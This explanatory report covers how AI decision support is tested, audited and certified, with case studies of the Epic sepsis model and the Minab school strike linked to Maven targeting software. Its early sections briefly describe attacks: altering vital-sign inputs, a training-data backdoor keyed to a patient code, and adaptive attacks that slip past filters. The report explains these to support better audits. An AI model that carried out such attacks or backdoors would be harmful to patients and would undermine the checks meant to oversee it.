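# Can AI decision support withstand accidents, attacks and errors, and how should certification test it?

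## Decision support, its failures and what a certificate claims

AI decision support is software that gives a person information, a ranking, a warning or a recommendation, while the person formally decides. Doctors use it to spot patients who are getting worse, banks use it to rank loan applicants, and pilots and military commanders use it to make sense of more sensor data than they could read themselves. Some programs follow rules that experts wrote. Many newer ones contain a model, a mathematical function whose settings a computer has fitted to past data. Because nobody wrote down the rule that such a model applies, it is hard to predict when its advice will be wrong. Buyers and regulators therefore want evidence that the software is robust, meaning that it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, and they often want that evidence as a certificate.

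A hospital ward alert is a common example of decision support. Every fifteen minutes the software reads each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and latest blood results, and a model turns them into a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, the nurse's phone buzzes. The nurse can go to the bedside, call a doctor, or ignore the alert because they saw the patient sitting up and eating lunch two minutes ago.

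In automatic decision-making, the software would order the blood test or transfer the patient itself, without the nurse. The distinction between decision support and automatic decision-making depends on how people use the advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores and left the lending decision to the banks. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that such scoring is lawful only under certain conditions. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court treated the score itself as a decision because a low one led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

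Since 2016, American law has excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the regulator's interpretation of that exclusion, which depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), reports the agency's position that software for time-critical decisions may not allow such review, and adds that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. It is therefore unclear whether an alert about a patient who may collapse within hours would count.

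Both legal tests depend on whether the person can really disagree. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should make them doubt it. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act names this tendency and singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". It also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, but a nurse's right to ignore the alert protects patients only to the extent that nurses exercise that right well.

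### Error, accident and attack

An error is a wrong output on an input that nobody tampered with. Suppose a patient takes beta blockers, drugs that keep the pulse low. An infection that would push most people's pulse to 120 leaves this patient's at 85, so the score stays low and the system sends no phone alert, even though every reading in the record is correct.

An accident is unintended harm from the whole system of model, data, procedures and people, whether or not the model's output was wrong. For example, a correct alert may go out at 7:05 p.m. to a nurse whose shift ended at 7:00, or reach the right nurse, who dismisses it after thirty false alarms that day. Automation bias can also turn a model's error into an accident, as when a nurse thinks a patient looks grey but trusts a wrongly low score and moves on.

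An attack is a deliberate change to inputs, training data or software, meant to make the system fail. For example, an attacker with access to the hospital network could change the blood pressure reading before the model receives it. An attacker could also have planted records in the training data a year earlier that taught the model to ignore any patient whose file contains a certain code. Security researchers call this kind of hidden trigger a backdoor.

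Suppose the vendor replays the records of 3,000 past patients who deteriorated, and the alert fires for every one. This is fairly good evidence that the alert withstands errors. If the vendor drew those patients at random from the kind the alert will meet, the true miss rate is probably below one in a thousand. (By a rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* independent trials puts the rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.) The test provides almost no evidence about accidents, because the replay involved no nurses, phones or shift changes. Nor does the miss rate measure resistance to attacks, because it describes records that turn up by chance, while an attacker searches for the combination of readings that the model gets wrong.

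Passing the other tests doesn't show that a system makes few errors either. A model that gives every patient the same low score would pass a pure stability test, because tampering with readings can't change its output, yet it would miss every patient who needs care. A drill in which nurses respond well to correct alerts doesn't measure how often the alerts are correct. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type.

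The encouraging result about errors depends on a condition that distribution shift can break. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. If another hospital has older patients or takes blood less often, its records will resemble the 3,000 replayed ones less closely. Makers can limit the problem by stating an operational domain, meaning the conditions of use for which they designed and tested the system, such as adults on general wards whose vital signs are recorded at least every four hours. The closest term in the AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, is "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. The same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which for the ward alert might be staff treating a silent phone as an all-clear. The data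 can still shift within the stated domain, for example if the laboratory buys a new blood analyser while the ward and patients stay the same.

For attacks, the threat model sets the limits by stating what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. An outsider who can alter one reading and never sees the resulting score is a far weaker opponent than a former employee with a copy of the model. Defences complicate the threat model because an attacker who knows about a particular defence can design an adaptive attack to get around it. If the hospital adds a filter that rejects implausible readings, rerunning last year's crude attacks will show a large improvement, but an adaptive attack would change six readings slightly and keep every reading plausible.

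### Making the claim testable

Owotogbe and colleagues, who drew up requirements for robustness audits from the research literature and a survey of practitioners, ask for a robustness claim to specify four things: the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the condition under which it must maintain it, and the criterion for passing. The claim "this system is robust" cannot be tested because it specifies only the system. Their example of a testable claim is that an image classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity. Blur, fog and changed lighting would be further conditions, each needing its own test.

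A testable claim for the ward alert might read as follows (the numbers are invented). Version 4.2 of the alert sends a warning at least two hours in advance for at least 85 of every 100 adults on a general ward who come to need intensive care, when up to two of the patient's readings are missing. It sends at most five false alarms for each true one.

The version number matters because an update can change the system's behaviour. The limit on false alarms matters because, without it, an alert that fires for every patient would pass. Tests cannot determine whether missing fifteen patients in a hundred is tolerable, so somebody has to make that medical and moral judgement.

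That claim concerns errors only. Claims about accidents and attacks need different contents in nearly every part:

| Failure | System | Behaviour | Condition | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Alert software, version 4.2 | Warns two hours before intensive care | True readings, up to two missing | 85 of 100 patients; at most five false alarms per true one |
| Accident | Software, phones, rota and nurses | A nurse reaches the bedside within 15 minutes of a correct alert | Night shift, with the usual load of false alarms | 95 of 100 correct alerts |
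| Attack | Software and its data feed | Warning still goes out for a deteriorating patient | Attacker knows the model and can shift each vital sign by up to 5 per cent | No successful attack on 99 of 100 patients |

The condition in the last row contains a perturbation domain, which is the set of input changes under which the output should stay acceptable. Here, the set is every combination of shifts of up to 5 per cent.

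### Tests, proofs, audits and certificates

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, quotes the international definition of testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a specified procedure. Testing does not include attestation, a formal statement that the object meets its requirements. A test report gives results only for the cases tested.

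Formal verification tries to cover all the cases at once, by proof. As a much too simple example, suppose the alert's score is a weighted sum, with 0.2 points for each heartbeat a minute and 0.5 for each breath a minute, and the alarm goes off at 30. A patient with a pulse of 110 and 24 breaths a minute scores 22 + 12 = 34. Suppose an attacker can shift the pulse by up to 5 beats and the breathing by up to 2 breaths. The score can then fall by at most 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 points, to 32. This proves that no change in the perturbation domain can silence the alarm, without testing each change. The proof would fail for a patient who scores 31, because the same attack could lower the score to 29.

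A result of this kind is a robustness guarantee. It bounds a model's behaviour over a perturbation domain, with certainty or with a stated probability. Most modern models are not weighted sums, and bounding them is much harder. The guarantee also does not cover changes outside its domain. An attacker who could lower the pulse reading by 25 beats would bring the score down to 29 and silence the alarm. The guarantee also does not show that the weights make medical sense, because the same arithmetic would work if they did not.

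Researchers often call a robustness guarantee a "certificate", but in regulation a certificate is a formal statement by a certification body or authority that a product, system or organisation met certain requirements. "Verification" also has more than one meaning. It can imply a mathematical proof, but in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, it means checking whether a specific claim is true.

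As Owotogbe and colleagues describe it, a robustness audit assesses whether test results, logs, monitoring data and documentation together support a stated claim within a stated scope. An audit can find that every test was sound but that the tests are still not enough to support the claim.

Conformity assessment covers any procedure for showing that something meets legal or standard requirements. The international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), sorts these activities by who performs them. The maker is the first party, a buyer or user the second, and an independent body the third. A consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. Certification is attestation by a third party, whereas a maker that attests that its own product conforms issues a supplier's declaration.

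A certificate claims only that an independent body has reviewed evidence and decided that the object fulfils specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces a note from the ISO/IEC vocabulary that such an assurance does not in itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate's usefulness depends on what the requirements cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If a standard covers only the cord and leaves out the heating element, meeting it doesn't show buyers that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a ward alert could be honestly certified against a standard that requires encrypted data and complete paperwork but doesn't cover missed patients.

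Certificates can also become outdated, so certifiers repeat some of the assessment at intervals, a practice called surveillance. This works well for products such as coffee pots. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about frontier AI can become misleading within days or weeks, as models, surrounding software and user behaviour change. They want findings to come with explicit conditions of validity and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

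### Model, system or organisation

A certificate for the ward alert could cover the model, the system or the organisation. The model is the function that turns readings into a score. The system also includes the data feed, the threshold, the screen and the phones, and on a broad definition the nurses and their rota. The organisation is the company that builds and updates the system, including its procedures for testing, complaints and security.

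Organisations can also be certified for their management systems. Carnahan and Phelps list ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 27001 for information security among the common standards. A vendor that holds both certificates has shown that it manages quality and information security as the standards require, but it may still sell an alert that misses patients on beta blockers.

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge overall risk from a partial unit of analysis. They have in mind people who test a model and draw conclusions about a company. A buyer makes the reverse mistake by taking a company's quality certificate to describe its product. The error matters most for accidents, since the vendor does not control the hospital's rota, and a certificate for the software as sold will usually leave the rota out.

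### What the assessor gets to see

With black-box access, an assessor can only feed inputs to the system and look at the outputs. White-box access also lets the assessor inspect the model's internal settings and intermediate calculations, including its gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also describe levels of grey-box access between these two, and "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

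Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access because there are far too many possible inputs to try, so assessors have to guess which ones matter. Assessors can therefore miss rare failures and backdoors. To find a backdoor in the ward alert, for example, they would have to try the one code in the patient file that switches it off. Gradients would guide the search for a damaging change. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the test cases can patch the answers to those and leave the flaw in place. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reaches a similar view, noting that results from sampling alone are sensitive to the techniques the evaluator uses.

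*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system. The two positions are compatible, but for decision support the second deserves more weight than it tends to get. Suppose the hospital's data feed sends a blood result in the wrong units. An assessor who queries the installed alert from end to end might notice the error, but one who receives only the model, even with full access to its internals, cannot. Neither assessor will learn that alerts go to nurses who have left for the day without checking incident logs and the rota.

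The usual objection to giving assessors deeper access to a model is secrecy. Casper and colleagues respond with arrangements that let assessors run any analysis they like without being able to copy the model. They also conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues include auditors' access in a scale of four assurance levels. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them near the bottom of the scale and could rule out material deception by the company at the top, but the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

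A reader can assess much of a certificate, a proof or a vendor's brochure by asking four questions. The same questions apply to hospital software, target selection and aircraft collision warnings. What did the maker or certifier claim, in all four parts? What did anyone test, on which object and with what access? What did the tests leave out? What happened when people used the system?

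## Hospital sepsis alerts tested outside the vendor's data

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff earlier. The model is a real product much like the ward alert, and hundreds of American hospitals have used it.

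The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotic orders, and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software recalculates each score about every 15 minutes, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

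### The Michigan test

In its documentation, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They went back through 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019 and compared the scores with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7 per cent. The AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the other results at the hospital's threshold of 6, which are easier to follow when scaled to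 1,000 stays:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert, here 22 of 66, or 33 per cent. Specificity is the share of other patients who trigger none, here 775 of 934, or 83 per cent. A nurse who receives the alerts will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, which was 22 of 181, or 12 per cent. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who are free of sepsis, was 95 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for a system that never issued an alert.

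Even the count of 22 correct alerts overstates the benefit, because most of those patients received antibiotics promptly anyway. In the full study, the model flagged 183 sepsis patients who did not receive them promptly, or about five in every 1,000 stays. Staff would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each of these patients.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. In a hospital where 20 in every 1,000 stays involve sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 7 true alerts and 167 false ones per 1,000 stays, so only 4 per cent of alerts would be right.

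### Why the vendor's figures did not carry over

Distribution shift is the most obvious possible explanation. Michigan Medicine was not one of the three organisations that supplied Epic's data, and its patients may have been sicker, or those with sepsis harder to tell from those without. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, describes a comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good alert would be especially useful at such hospitals.

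*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports Michigan's result. It pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65, though results differed between sites far more than chance could explain. But a sepsis model can perform well at another hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of a different health system and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960.

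A second explanation is that Epic and the Michigan researchers used different labels for who had sepsis and when it began. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, partly in combination with diagnosis codes. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan side attributes the disagreement to these definitions. It accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise.

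*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 encounters under three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which researchers favour, and 0.94 under one used for hospital quality reporting, and a vendor could honestly quote any of the three. However, the share of alerts that were correct was highest under Sepsis-3 at every threshold.

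Sepsis-3 also makes the label depend on treatment. In the usual computerised version, a patient counts as septic only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics around the time the patient's organ function got worse. If nobody recognises and treats the sepsis, the patient counts as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders then help the patient meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both problems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

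The third explanation is probably the most damaging for decision support. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, antibiotics or a lactate test (a blood test for signs that organs lack oxygen). Those orders and their results enter the record, so a model that uses them can raise its score because the doctor is already worried. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) points out that such data may arrive too late to speed up treatment.

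Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered some test or treatment for possible sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the late scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
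| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is slightly worse than chance. Part of the fall may simply be because the records held fewer orders at that early stage, so the model had less data. But a nurse who needs an early warning still can't rely on the alert. There is also a risk of automation bias, because a doctor may take the alert as independent confirmation of the same suspicion that produced it.

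### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. The threshold they used, 6, was within Epic's own recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed more than the 67 per cent of sepsis patients it missed at 6. Tuning the threshold would not change the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account.

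Some of Epic's reply was stronger. Epic said that hospital administrators could see the full formula, its inputs and its accuracy measurements, so the model was less secret than critics suggested. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also argued the model, in live use, would probably have caught those 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A hospital with enough nurses might accept 38 alerts for each of them. Dutta and colleagues summarise a before-and-after study that found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. They consider the study highly prone to bias, because a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis also finds milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone.

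Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with an ensemble of decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition as its label, and can be retrained on each hospital's own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version at four health systems, on 227,091 encounters recorded after it went live. Every site had retrained it first. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis. The AUCs were then 0.80 to 0.90, well above the first version's 0.47.

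Dutta and colleagues report a similar finding from Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, where the model ran silently so it could not influence treatment. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUC did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order. They conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly, which seems generous given the lactate result.

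False alarms remain a problem with the new version. In Wong and colleagues' study, with the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

The researchers also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using early scores until one is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. A sensitivity of 60 per cent among the rest amounts to a warning for only about 42 per cent of all cases.

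Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, question how the AUC is calculated. Most studies use only each patient's highest score, taken from before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. Applied to 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, this method gave the model's second version an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for each true one. Tufts had not retrained the model, which may explain some of its weak performance but not the difference between the two calculations.

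Many hospitals mute repeat alerts, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the alert load. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute a later alert that would have been useful. Muting doesn't change the model's output, so testing the model alone would not reveal this accident risk.

None of these newer studies measured whether patients lived longer.

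### What the FDA requires of a sepsis tool

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, with the agency's explanations, the four criteria that decision support software must meet to stay outside American device regulation. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional review the basis for them. Software that estimates someone's future risk of a heart attack from blood pressure and smoking history can fall outside regulation, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device. The FDA reasons that urgency leaves less time for review and makes automation bias worse.

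Commentators disagree about how much the 2026 guidance loosened the rules. Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, whereas the Docnotes blog post *Clinical decision support* (2026) describes a meaningful expansion of what can operate without oversight. Docnotes notes that software that detects sepsis from real-time data is still regulated, so the guidance changed little for sepsis.

The FDA authorised its first sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, only in April 2024. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using other sepsis tools that the FDA had not reviewed. Epic's model had been on the market for six years by then.

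The FDA (2024) order for ImmunoScore also set the requirements for later products of the same type. Makers must test on representative patients whose records were not used in training, and justify both how they decided who had sepsis and their performance goals. They must examine what happens when inputs vary slightly or are missing, and show that the intended users can interpret the output correctly. The label must describe when the device may perform below expectations. After launch, makers must monitor performance, investigate any changes and have a procedure for telling users how well the device currently works.

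This is a much better specification than an AUC in a vendor's document, but the agency may not apply it strictly. In April 2026 it cleared a sepsis flag from the company Bayesian Health as "substantially equivalent" to ImmunoScore, a product already on the market, meaning that the flag raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA (2026) clearance file describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, in which physicians judged whether possible cases were sepsis. The company aimed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the device flags more than 80 per cent of septic encounters. It missed that goal, flagging 79.4 per cent, with a confidence interval from 74.2 to 84.6. The FDA cleared it on the "totality" of its performance, including the share of flags that were correct, which was 11.7 per cent.

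The agency may have been right to do so, since a tool that screens everyone will have more false alarms than ImmunoScore, which doctors use only on patients they already suspect of having sepsis. But an acceptance criterion is much less useful if a product can fail it and still be cleared. The definition of success was also lenient. A flag counted if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, and the model's inputs include medication, procedure and consultation orders. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, company officials call it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinical suspicion. The headline result in the file cannot establish that, but discarding late scores, as Kamran and colleagues did, could show whether it is true.

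Updates pose a further problem because clearance covers the version the maker submitted. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed makers to seek advance approval for changes through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it plans, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. Bayesian Health's clearance includes no such plan, so the company must check each change against the FDA's ordinary guidance on when a modified device needs another review.

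Hospitals retrain Epic's second version themselves, so such a plan for a model like it would have to cover a procedure that produces a different model at each site. For example, the plan could fix the inputs and the training method, and set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false alarm rate that each retrained model must meet on recent local patients before it goes live.

### What local testing would have caught

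A hospital can run a model silently for a few months, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. At Michigan, a silent run would have revealed the AUC of 0.63 before any nurse received an alert, and shown whether the scores rose before or after doctors acted.

The second version performs better but also needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. If a vendor had tested only at Emory and recommended 37 to everyone, Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The share of sepsis cases lost to the missing blood count ranged from 10 to 30 per cent across the four systems. It depends partly on how quickly staff draw blood and the laboratory processes it, which a vendor can't measure in advance for every customer.

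Monitoring has to continue after launch to catch distribution shift and the effects of updates. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no drift, but the study lasted less than six months. Monitoring is also harder once alerts go live, because the alerts influence the orders that define a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the switch to the new version and found no significant difference, which is somewhat reassuring. A hospital could also have physicians review a random sample of records, including those of patients who never triggered an alert.

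All this takes staff and data that many hospitals lack. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. Even if they pooled those cases, a measured sensitivity of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points. Small hospitals will have to share results with similar ones, or rely on the vendor to publish results from hospitals like theirs.

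## Military target selection and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, is decision-support software that military commanders use to find targets and choose which to strike. By early 2026 it included Claude, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) from the AI company Anthropic. The US military relied on Maven in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a missile destroyed much of a primary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children.

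### From sensor data to an approved strike

Much about Maven is secret, but public accounts agree on the broad sequence, which starts with data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a data-fusion program, meaning it combines sources such as satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports into one picture. The military also keeps a separate, official target database, which records what each known site is and where it is.

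The next step is detection, in which image models mark objects that may be military, such as vehicles or launchers. According to Pentagon figures first published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and current models may do much better. Detection also matters less for a building that is already in the database, as the one in Minab was.

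The software then helps rank the possible targets and match weapons to them. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because software that picks points of interest out of a mass of data strongly influences what commanders look at, even if a person formally creates each target.

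Under American doctrine, a commander makes the final decision on whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, a process called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Vetting is optional, so a commander can approve a target without anyone having rechecked that intelligence.

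O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry calculate that this was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, about 340 a day. They also cite a book on Maven for the claim that the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

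### What is known about the strike

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that the building was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website, and the title of The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* suggests it was easy to find.

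The evidence that an American missile hit the school is very strong. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had done it, but offered no evidence. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

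The weapon that hit the school apparently struck where it was aimed, so a stray missile is an unlikely explanation. Polskie Radio quotes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, who called the strikes on the school and the neighbouring base "perfectly precise" and thought misidentification was the most likely cause.

### What officials have told reporters

Most of the explanation for the misidentification comes from unnamed officials. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said that Central Command used coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. It adds that staff reviewed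 the building several times without updating its entry, and that the database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual input, and has an automated replacement that is years late.

CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users that the information about the site was outdated, and that users ignored the warnings. This is a different failure from the lost note, although both may have happened. If the note never reached the people choosing targets, the military needs to connect its databases, but doing so would not stop people from ignoring the warnings they receive.

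Bloomberg News reported in September that officials also blamed over-reliance on AI and cuts in staff who work on protecting civilians. Its sources said that shortly before the war, Trump had pressed for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to compile targets. The claim about over-reliance is the hardest to assess because the officials have not publicly identified a recommendation that somebody trusted too much, or shown what that person would otherwise have done.

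### What is denied or still unknown

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Both statements could be true even if the software presented the school to a commander as a target. Amodei's answer suggests that a model's maker may be unable to investigate an accident involving its product when the customer's records are secret.

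It is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude processed this target. The New York Times reported that investigators looked into whether AI models or other data software were to blame, but the Pentagon has not published their answer. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. That is a view of what commanders should do, so it is weak evidence that the vetting took place.

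The Pentagon's review could settle much of this. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the military had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and planned to interview everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike. An official cited by KEYT said investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Central Command's chief said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon still had not released them.

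An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a lack of early information does not explain the delay.

### An accident without a wrong output

Suppose Maven did process the target. The database entry describes a naval facility at certain coordinates. The software copies the coordinates correctly, gives the facility high priority because the president wants Iran's navy destroyed, and proposes a Tomahawk, a sensible weapon for a fixed building. A commander reads the entry and approves the strike, which kills 156 people. An ordinary test of ranking or summarising would detect no mistake by the model.

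Whether recommending a strike on a school is a wrong output depends on what the software was supposed to do. It worked correctly if its job was only to rank the database entries it received, but if it was supposed to find lawful targets, it failed, and its makers should have had it check whether the entries were still true. O'Connor reports former officials' view that AI-supported systems largely performed their tasks as programmed, which fits the narrower job of ranking entries. Buyers should define the software's job in the specification before anyone tests the system.

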